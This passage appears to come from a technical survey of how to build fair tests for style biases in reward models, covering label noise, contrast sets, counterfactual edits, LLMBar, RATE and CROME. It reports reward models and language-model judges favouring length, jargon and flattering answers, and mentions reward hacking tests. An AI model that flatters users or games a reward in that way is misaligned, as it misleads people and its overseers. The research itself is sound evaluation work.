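Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 9,000 of 10,000 pairs, and 10% of the labels are wrong regardless of length. A wrong label swaps the better and worse answers, so it makes an aligned pair look reversed. Labelling errors will therefore make 900 of the 9,000 aligned pairs look reversed, and 900 of the 1,000 truly reversed pairs will keep their correct labels.

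| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks aligned | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 |
| Looks reversed | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

Half of the 18% of pairs that look reversed are mislabelled. A reward model that always prefers the truly better answer would therefore score 98.8% on the pairs that look aligned and 50% on those that look reversed. A builder who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the model was heavily biased towards length.

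In general, if a is the true share of aligned pairs and e the error rate, a perfect reward model's accuracy on the pairs that look reversed is

(1 − a)(1 − e) / [(1 − a)(1 − e) + ae].

The problem is milder when the cue agrees with the label closer to half the time. In the HH test pairs, the longer answer was labelled as better 58% of the time. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect reward model would score about 93% on the aligned pairs and 86% on the reversed pairs. With 25% wrong, it would score about 85% and 61%. The ordinary Qwen model scored only about 4 points below each of the last two figures, so label errors at that rate could account for nearly all of its 24-point gap. Such errors could not fully explain the ordinary Gemma model's 33-point gap. Zhao and colleagues treat near-equal accuracy in the two groups as a success, but if errors were that common, it would suggest a bias towards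 short answers. They leave open whether human preference should be independent of length.

This assumes that annotators make mistakes equally often in both directions. If they tend to choose long answers, as Zhao and colleagues believe, their mistakes will make a reversed pair look aligned more often than they make an aligned pair look reversed, and the reversed group will be cleaner than the calculation suggests.

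The remedy is to relabel the reversed group, which costs less than relabeling all 10,000 pairs because the group has only 1,800. The new annotators should see neither the original labels nor the reward model's scores. If a second annotator also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first, they will confirm 810 of the correct labels and 90 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed pairs raises a perfect reward model's score from 50% to 90%. Requiring a third annotator to agree leaves 729 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, which raises the score to 98.8%. The actual improvement will be smaller because real annotators tend to mislabel the same difficult pairs.

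Relabelling also removes pairs on which careful people disagree, which makes the reversed group easier. To keep the comparison fair, the builder should relabel a random sample of the aligned pairs in the same way and drop disputed pairs from both groups.

Using reward models to find wrong labels is risky when building a reversed test. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training ten reward models on the same preference data in different orders, then treating pairs on which their scores contradicted the label as probably mislabelled. This may work for cleaning training data. But if all ten models favour length, their scores will also contradict the correct label when the better answer is short, and the filter will delete the pairs that reveal the bias.

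Research on classifiers has a related problem. Some training methods find neglected groups by giving more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong, but these often include mislabelled ones. For this reason, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) treats spurious correlations and label noise together.

### Reversed pairs may be harder or about other topics

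Even with perfect labels, naturally reversed pairs are not a random sample. Short answers may win mainly on prompts that ask for a single fact, while long answers may win mainly on requests for advice. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length, and it ranks 90% of factual pairs and 60% of creative-writing pairs correctly. If creative writing makes up 20% of the aligned group and 80% of the reversed group, with factual pairs making up the rest, the model's accuracy is 84% on aligned pairs and 66% on reversed pairs, an 18-point gap due entirely to the different mix of topics.

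Koh and colleagues similarly warn that annotators of CivilComments might disagree more about comments that mention certain identities, which would make those groups harder for any classifier. One way to check is to train a classifier on a single group and see how well it does there, but they could not do this because comments mentioning black people made up less than 4% of the training data.

For preference pairs, a builder can compare the two groups within each topic, or reweight the aligned group to match the reversed group's mix of topics. In the example above, either method removes the gap. Neither corrects for unrecorded differences, such as how subtle the error in the worse answer is. How often new annotators agree with one another in each group gives a rough measure of difficulty. If they agree on 90% of aligned pairs and 70% of reversed ones, a reward model with a similar gap in accuracy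 may have no bias.

### Do benchmarks built from groups agree?

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that different datasets often favour different training methods. They should favour the same methods if worst-group accuracy measures how well a method prevents reliance on cues. In published results for 22 methods, results on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings.

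To find out which benchmarks deserved trust, they set three requirements. Ordinary training should produce unequal accuracy across groups. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. And benchmarks that are hard for the same reason should rank methods similarly. For the last requirement they needed a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the cue:

K = log [P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model)].

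The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the cue. A high K means that discouraging the cue helps the worst group a lot. K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise.

Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments met all three requirements. ImageNetBG, another dataset about image backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI met the first two but failed the third, although it was one of the three datasets on which Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated group DRO. Its groups differ widely in accuracy, but its K was slightly below zero. Sagawa and colleagues had found that reweighting works badly on MultiNLI, so the reweighted model might have caused the low K. Bell and colleagues checked this by calculating K with group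 DRO instead, and the two versions of K correlated at 0.97 across their datasets. A large accuracy gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that the cue causes it.

They advise choosing a training method by its results on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets, though mostly by about a point or less. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, it did almost 8 points worse than choosing by the average over valid benchmarks. The evidence for matching by K is modest, and there is hardly any for text, because K values from different kinds of network are not comparable and the only other text benchmark in the study was MultiNLI, which left CivilComments with no valid benchmark to be matched with.

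Later work extends the criticism. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes ordinary training's frequent wins on popular tests of robustness to new data to the tests themselves, many of which do not change the spurious correlations in a way that harms a model relying on them. Waterbirds has also become less dependable as models have changed. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) drops it because three modern image models did not pick up the background cue. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% even when background and bird always matched in training. Yet *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) records 56.5% on Waterbirds and 44.0% on CivilComments. *SpurLens* (2025) found gaps in every multimodal language model it tested on Waterbirds, but cautions that the pasted images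 may confuse such models for reasons unrelated to the background.

To run a version of the agreement test on reward models, a builder can make two reversed sets for the same cue from different datasets and check whether they rank the models similarly. The rankings can also agree because some models are more capable overall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies similar checks to 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that one dominant ability may drive scores on many of them, whatever they are meant to measure. Comparing models on the gap between aligned and reversed accuracy, instead of on reversed accuracy alone, removes part of this effect.

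## Editing responses by hand

Reversed pairs selected from existing data can differ from aligned pairs in topic and difficulty as well as in the cue. Editing largely avoids this because a builder can make both kinds of pair from the same answer by changing only one thing, such as a fact or the length. The technique and most of the evidence on how well it works come from research on text classifiers.

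### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that dataset creators make small edits to some test items, usually so that the correct label changes. The edits fill gaps that the training and test data share. SNLI, for example, labels sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The word "cat" almost never appears in its entailment pairs, so a classifier can rule out entailment whenever it sees "cat", and the ordinary test set will not expose the shortcut.

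Let x be a test item and d a measure of distance between texts. The local decision boundary around x consists of all nearby items together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set is a sample from this neighbourhood. Gardner and colleagues do not calculate d for text. Instead, an expert judges whether an edited item is close enough to the original, and follows four rules:

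- The edit is small, so that any shortcut in the original survives.
- It normally changes the correct label.
- It tests an ability the dataset already covered, without adding a new kind of difficulty.
- The editor does not look at a model's answers while editing, because the set would then collect that model's quirks.

For instance, changing "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Gardner and colleagues prefer to have the dataset's authors make the edits rather than crowdworkers, because the authors know best which abilities the test is meant to measure.

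Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. If every edit changes the label, a model that ignores the edited words scores zero, however accurate it is on the originals.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The scores below are accuracies for some datasets and measures of agreement with the correct answer for others.

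| Dataset | Task | Edited items | Sets | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 994 | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 488 | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 401 | 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 150 | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
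| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 217 | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic | 947 | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions about who a pronoun refers to | 700 | 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause to a new situation | 974 | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 339 | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 646 | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

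The models were small by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The edited items being harder to read explains only part of the drops in the models' scores. On IMDb, PERSPECTRUM, Quoref and ROPES, people who had not written the edits scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on edited items than on originals, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower.

Consistency can also show whether a model's errors on the original and edited sentences are related, which the two separate scores cannot. In the UD English sets, each with one original and one edited sentence, the model was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of sets, but it did so in only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues found that it tended to attach the phrase to the same word regardless of what the phrase contained.

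### Flipping the label with the fewest changes

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used similar edits to make training data. The researchers asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the reviews coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker turned a negative review positive by changing "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, on the revised versions, or on both.

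| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | Original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Linear (SVM) | Revised | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Linear (SVM) | Both | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Original | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | Revised | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| BERT | Both | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier did little better than chance when it was trained on one version and tested on the other. BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, lost much less accuracy. Training on both versions helped, and the extra data was not the main reason, since a linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews still got only 54.3% of the revisions right.

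The reversal comes from the words that editors left in place. "Horror" was more common in negative reviews, and editors had no reason to remove it when they made a review positive, so in the revised reviews it was more common in positive ones. The same happens to any feature that editors leave alone, even one that nobody has identified. The revised reviews therefore work as a confounder-reversed test for a classifier trained on the originals.

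Kaushik and colleagues measured this effect on SNLI. Editors rewrote the first sentence of each pair twice, once for each of the other two labels, and kept the second sentence. A classifier given only the second sentence, which should not be enough to tell the label, was right on 69.0% of the original pairs but only 15.4% of the rewritten ones. Because the second sentence stayed the same, so did the classifier's prediction, which was wrong for both rewrites if it had been right for the original and right for one of them if it had been wrong. The expected accuracy on the rewrites is therefore (100% − 69%) / 2 = 15.5%, almost exactly the measured result.

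### Four versions of one answer

A reward model scores answers instead of labelling them, so a builder has to turn these edits into pairs. A quality edit changes the answer's quality without changing the cue, for example by replacing one fact with a false one of the same length. Used alone, it produces a pair that is tied on the cue. A cue edit changes the cue without changing quality, for example by removing padding, and used alone it produces a counterfactual pair, in which neither answer is better. Making a reversed pair from a single answer requires both edits.

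Suppose a user asks what to do with leftover rice, and the original answer is correct but padded: "Leftover rice is common in most kitchens, and it can make a very good meal. Cool the rice, refrigerate it within an hour, and fry it with egg tomorrow." The cue edit deletes the opening sentence, which contains no advice. The quality edit changes "within an hour" to "after eight hours", which is dangerous because bacteria can multiply in warm rice and leave a toxin that frying does not destroy. The two edits give four versions, shown here with invented reward model scores.

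| Version | Opening sentence | When to refrigerate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (original) | Kept | Within an hour | 2.0 |
| Correct, short | Deleted | Within an hour | 1.4 |
| Wrong, long | Kept | After eight hours | 1.6 |
| Wrong, short | Deleted | After eight hours | 0.9 |

Four of the six possible comparisons have a better answer.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Kind of pair | Lead of the better answer | Ranked correctly? |
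|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | Wrong, short | Aligned | +1.1 | Yes |
| Correct, long | Wrong, long | Tied on length | +0.4 | Yes |
| Correct, short | Wrong, short | Tied on length | +0.5 | Yes |
| Correct, short | Wrong, long | Reversed | −0.2 | No |

The other two comparisons hold quality fixed and explain the failure. Padding raises the correct answer's score by 0.6 points and the wrong answer's by 0.7. In the short version, the error lowers the score by only 0.5 points, so the padded wrong answer scores higher than the short correct one.

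The reward model ranks three of the four pairs correctly but fails the item on consistency, which requires both correct versions to outscore both wrong ones. A scorer that always prefers the longer answer fails every item. One that always prefers the shorter answer also fails every item, although it would get 100% on a fully reversed test. The chance level is one item in six, the pass rate for a scorer that orders the four versions at random. Consistency does not show which comparison failed, so a builder should also report accuracy on the reversed pairs.

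A builder who already has an aligned pair can instead make two quality edits, putting an error into the long correct answer and repairing the short wrong one. This swaps the label and keeps everything else, as in the rewritten film reviews. It also reverses how stylistic habits relate to the label, including habits that nobody has listed. However, many bad answers need more than a small repair.

### LLMBar and the Focus subset

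Some test sets give the worse answer a more attractive surface without editing one answer into another. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. Its 319 adversarial pairs include 134 that the researchers made as follows:

1. Take an instruction and find a closely related but different one in the same dataset.
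2. Have a weak language model answer the original instruction.
3. Pair this answer with one to the related instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.
4. Collect eight verdicts from judges based on ChatGPT, and drop the pair if most of them choose the intended answer.
5. Check the remaining pairs by hand and correct them where necessary.

One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. A weak model answered "144", and the researchers corrected this to "96", which is the whole of the better answer. The worse answer explains the general formula in full sentences without applying it. For the other adversarial pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or the misleading answer, or the researchers constructed the pair themselves.

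Two reward models from 2023 ranked 68% and 70% of LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs correctly, but averaged only 31% and 38% on the adversarial pairs. The labels appear sound, since two experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled adversarial pairs. But the low scores partly reflect the fourth step, which keeps the pairs that ChatGPT tends to get wrong. Any reward model with similar weaknesses will do badly on these pairs, and the lower-scoring model was trained on labels written by language models. Gardner and colleagues keep models out of the editing process for this reason. The two answers in an LLMBar pair also differ in many ways, so a wrong ranking does not show which cue caused it.

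The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 follows LLMBar's approach. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly alter each of 495 user prompts, then used answers to the altered prompts as the worse answers. Each item has one answer to the original prompt and three that do not properly address it. For example, one prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, but the worse answers instead discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. The researchers checked the method by hand but did not check every item.

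Focus is a weaker test of surface cues than LLMBar. It draws answers from a mixed pool of eight language models without requiring the worse answers to come from the stronger models, and it doesn't filter them against a judge. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 98.4%. Scores also depended heavily on training data. Among reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model, the best scored 71.3% after training on the Tulu preference data and 93.7% after training on Skywork's. A high Focus score shows that a reward model can detect off-topic answers, but it is little evidence of whether the model overvalues length or polish.

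### Do the criticisms of edited data apply to tests?

Edits can leave traces that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell revised film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On SNLI, it beat always guessing "revised" by about 3 points at most. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) warns that edited test items can contain artificial phrases that rarely occur in practice, even when language researchers write them. If only the worse answers in a test have been edited, a reward model can pass by penalising odd phrasing. Malik and colleagues found a related problem in another part of RewardBench 2, where reward models caught natural errors less easily than errors a language model had been told to make.

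A builder can reduce the problem by editing both answers. In the rice example, each answer in the reversed pair has one edit, but the aligned pair compares the untouched original with an answer edited twice. Any penalty for editing therefore raises accuracy on aligned pairs and makes the effect of length look larger than it is. Rewording a harmless phrase in the original would make the comparison fairer.

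Editors' habits can also create new cues. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that words such as "not" predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited SNLI data than in the original. Models trained on the edited data were less accurate on items where that shortcut fails (49.6%, against 57.5% for ordinary training). If editors of a reward-model test spoil answers mainly by inserting "not", a model could pass just by giving lower scores to answers that contain the word. The builder will catch this by running the counts used to audit training data on the edited pairs too.

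A more serious problem is that editors change only the features they think of. When two workers revised the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. Joshi and He show how this can harm training. Suppose two features determine the label and editors change only one of them. The other stays the same while the label flips, as a spurious feature would, so the model learns to ignore it. In their simplified linear model, training on such edits is worse than training on unedited data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal. In their experiments, a model trained on edits that inserted words got 79.3% of similar edits right. On edits involving negation, it got only 55.0% right, while a model trained on ordinary data got 69.3%.

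The reward model is not trained on a test set, so the test set cannot do this kind of harm. But it covers only the errors that editors introduced, and a reward model that catches false facts may miss omitted steps. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot confirm that a model is sound. They recommend recording the type of each edit, which makes some gaps visible. On DROP, their model scored 67.5 when an edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when an edit reordered events. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) suggests using machine-written edits to find weak points for human editors to focus on, although some of its machine-written sets were easier than the original test.

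Untouched features can also make a test label wrong, because a small error may not outweigh the useful detail left in a long answer.

The evidence that edited data improves training is mixed. Kaushik and colleagues found that it usually helped on reviews from other sources. With edited data, BERT reached 85.1% on Amazon reviews, against 80.0% with the same amount of original data. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that a model trained on 8,300 original and edited SNLI pairs did no better on a different dataset than one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs, and did worse on items with added negation. The edited data contained only about 70% as many distinct phrases of two to four words, because each edit repeated most of its original. Larger edits may work better. *NeuroCounterfactuals*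 (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) reports that looser, more varied machine-written revisions beat hand-made ones in some settings.

Edited items are still useful in tests despite these training results. Repetition makes for poor training data, but in a test it lets a builder attribute a change in score to the edit. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited items for evaluation.

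## Rewriting responses with a language model

A language model can edit answers much faster and more cheaply than people. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60. The model is usually told to add or remove one feature and change nothing else. Language models are better at making the requested change than at leaving the rest alone, and the effect of the stray changes on the reward can be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

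### Why a single rewrite misleads

Reber and colleagues showed that a language model can change more than the intended feature when it rewrites a text. They tested a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6 on a reward model. When they asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. This false effect grew as the researchers added more typos. Comparing the average scores of the unrewritten reviews that did and did not begin with a vowel was also misleading, because only the first group had typos.

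When a language model rewrites a response, corrected spelling is easy to notice, but the rewrite also takes on the model's general style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour particular models' styles, so comparing an original with its rewrite is partly a comparison of two writers' styles.

### RATE: comparing two rewrites

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, leaves the original out of the comparison.

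1. Take an answer that has the feature and have a language model remove it.
2. Give the result back to the model and have it restore the feature.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
4. For answers that lack the feature, add it first and then remove it.

In the vowel example, GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again. The typos did not come back, and the score stayed at −5.6. The difference in score between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct.

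Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimate for the n₁ answers that had the feature originally is

ATT = average of r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and for the n₀ answers that lacked it,

ATU = average of r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

ATT and ATU are the average treatment effects on the treated and on the untreated. The overall effect is their weighted average, (n₁ATT + n₀ATU) / (n₁ + n₀). ATT and ATU can differ, for instance if padding helps a terse answer more than one that is already long.

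Reber and colleagues prove that these estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. Second, the score is a sum, g + h, where g depends on the feature and on whatever rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and h depends on what rewriting may disturb, such as spelling. An original and its rewrite can differ in both g and h, but two rewrites have the same h on average, so subtracting their scores leaves only the difference in g.

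Either assumption can fail. If the rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of headings. If a reward model deducts more for typos in long answers than in short ones, the score is not a simple sum of the effects of length and typos.

The proof also assumes that the side effects of each rewrite are independent of earlier rewrites. If each rewrite instead loses a little useful detail, the twice-rewritten version is slightly worse, which makes ATT too low and ATU too high. If the loss is the same in both directions, these errors cancel when half the original answers have the feature, so a builder should start with equal numbers of answers with and without it.

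In a second experiment, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because length should hardly affect its output. They made long reviews in the data increasingly likely to be positive. The simple difference in averages rose as this correlation strengthened. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

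On real reward models, simple averages gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing simple averages. RATE also showed a smaller improvement than simple averages did for a reward model whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

RATE measures how the score shifts between equally good answers, but the same precaution works for reversed pairs. To pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one, the builder can lengthen the correct answer and then shorten it, and shorten the wrong answer and then lengthen it. Both answers have then been rewritten twice, so a reward model can't separate them by traces of rewriting alone.

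### Skew and miscalibration

RATE does not show whether people share a reward model's preferences, so Bharadwaj and colleagues tested both on pairs of rewrites. For each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o answer them, then rewrite each answer to add the feature and then again to remove it. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For flattery, the researchers generated queries that express an opinion, such as one calling modern art lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, 78 written by people and 22 generated.

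Three people judged each pair. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three language model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They used two measures. Over n pairs,

skew = (number of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature) / n

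miscalibration = (number of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree) / n.

The ideal skew is the human rate, not 50%. The table gives averages for the four reward models.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Flattery | Below the human rate | About 50% | 40.6% |
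| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the other rows and the overall average of 39.4%. The reward models preferred the longer version nearly twice as often as people did, so length bias remains even when both versions are rewrites. The language-model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, far more often than people did.

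Miscalibration is hard to interpret without the two skews, which measure how often reward models and people each choose the version with the feature. If a reward model and people each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but independently of each other, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Much of the close agreement on structure therefore comes from both sides nearly always choosing it. For jargon, independent choices at the measured rates would produce 49% disagreement. The actual disagreement was above 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

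The human verdicts on length and flattery were also noisy, with the three judges unanimous less often than chance would predict, so the skews are a better basis for comparison on those features. Agreement was highest on vagueness, where about 57% of verdicts were unanimous.

Vagueness has a different problem because the rewriting changes the content on purpose. The model is instructed to add vagueness by covering a wider range of points without much detail, and to remove it by covering one point in more depth. The two versions therefore make different claims, and people may be choosing the more useful one. A preference for the vague version is still a fault in a reward model, but it isn't purely an effect of style. Bharadwaj and colleagues also always start from an ordinary answer, so the version without the feature has been rewritten one more time than the version with it. If each rewrite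 loses some quality, their skews will be slightly too high.

### CROME: editing quality instead of style

Rewrites can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a training method that needs no list of cues. For each prompt, a language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists qualities that should matter, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites worse answers to improve one of these qualities and better answers to damage one. The reward model learns to prefer the improved version to the original, and the original to the damaged version.

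These edits can bring cues with them. In one published example, improving the accuracy of an answer about global warming also adds explanation. CROME counters this with neutral pairs, in which two answers appear under an unrelated question. One example places two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy under a question about computer communication standards. Neither answer is any use there, so differences in length or polish should not affect the score, and the correct label is a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on such a pair is

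−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. The reward model could learn to ignore style only when an answer is off-topic, so whether it also ignores style in relevant answers has to be tested.

The most relevant test uses 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. These are reversed pairs, and CROME's rewriting recipe did not produce them. An ordinary reward model ranked 65.3% correctly, RRM (an earlier method that also augments the training data) 68.6%, and CROME 83.1%. When the gap was at least 100 tokens, CROME's accuracy was 83.2%. Gemini sometimes includes conciseness in its list of qualities, so CROME may have learned directly to reward brevity. But its accuracy on all of RewardBench also rose, from 81.2% to 87.8%, so it did not simply replace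 a preference for long answers with one for short answers.

reWordBench applies harmless changes to prompts and answers. Average accuracy on it was 60.0% for the ordinary reward model, 64.7% for RRM and 73.1% for CROME. Results improved on 21 of the 23 kinds of change but fell by 31 points on one that appends code. The gain on RewardBench 2 was smaller, with CROME scoring 63.6% overall and RRM 62.0%. CROME did worse than RRM there on mathematics and precise instructions.

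### When training and test pairs share a recipe

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases they had measured. For each feature, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the worse answer. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, training them to prefer the better answer, which was left unchanged. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

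| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. Even these are hard to interpret, because GPT-4o added the features to the training and test answers under the same instructions. A reward model could have learned to penalise the particular phrases GPT-4o uses when asked to sound technical, which would improve its test results without reducing its preference for jargon from other writers. It could not have improved just by penalising every rewrite, because both answers in each test pair are rewrites.

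The changes in skew suggest that the reward models learned to penalise the features rather than match human preferences. Skew fell for all five features, including structure and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. The training pairs encourage this because the added feature always appears in the worse answer.

An independent test would use rewrites from another language model with different instructions, or no rewrites at all. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test without rewrites, Arena-StyleConflict, from human votes between chatbots. They kept 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy. This low average is hard to interpret because some of the votes are probably mistakes, and selecting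 pairs that go against the usual preference for longer answers concentrates those mistakes. A change in a reward model's accuracy on the same 1,000 pairs is more informative.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the five reward models on rewritten pairs targeting particular features, as a baseline for their own method. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 points on Arena-StyleConflict, 2.0 on the hard setting of RM-Bench (also built from rewrites) and 3.5 on JudgeBiasBench, a test of biases in judges. On Arena-StyleConflict, one model gained 15 points and the other four gained an average of 1.5. One of those four got worse on both Arena-StyleConflict and RM-Bench. These gains are mostly much smaller than those on jargon and vagueness in the shared-recipe test. The experiments used different models and features, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much of a shared-recipe gain carries over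 to other tests.

An independent test also needs a control for the extra training. *RewardExplainer* fine-tuned three reward models on rewritten pairs, and separately on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On an outside test of reward hacking, the ordinary data alone produced 60–71% of the improvement seen with rewritten pairs. An independent test should also include aligned pairs, which Arena-StyleConflict lacks, to detect a reward model that has learned to penalize all long answers.

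### Checking each rewrite

The simplest check is whether the feature changed as intended. A builder can count tokens or headings in both versions, and have a person or a second language model check for jargon or flattery. Rewrites that remove a feature deserve closer checking than those that add one. *RewardExplainer* compared rewriting methods on 50 answer pairs, using language models to score each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it changed the target feature and preserved everything else. With a direct instruction, rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.4, and those that removed one averaged 8.0. When the system first located the relevant passages and gave them to the rewriter, the averages rose to 9.6 for additions and 9.3 for removals. GPT-5-mini both wrote the rewrites and gave these scores, but a second model's scores were also lower for removals and higher for the guided rewrites.

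Checking that a rewrite preserved the content is harder. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether the meaning was the same. In one condition, this change was the only edit. In another, a language model had also reworded the surrounding text while keeping the altered sentence word for word. The table shows how often each judge wrongly judged the meaning to be the same.

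| Judge | Planted change only | Full rewrite | Full rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

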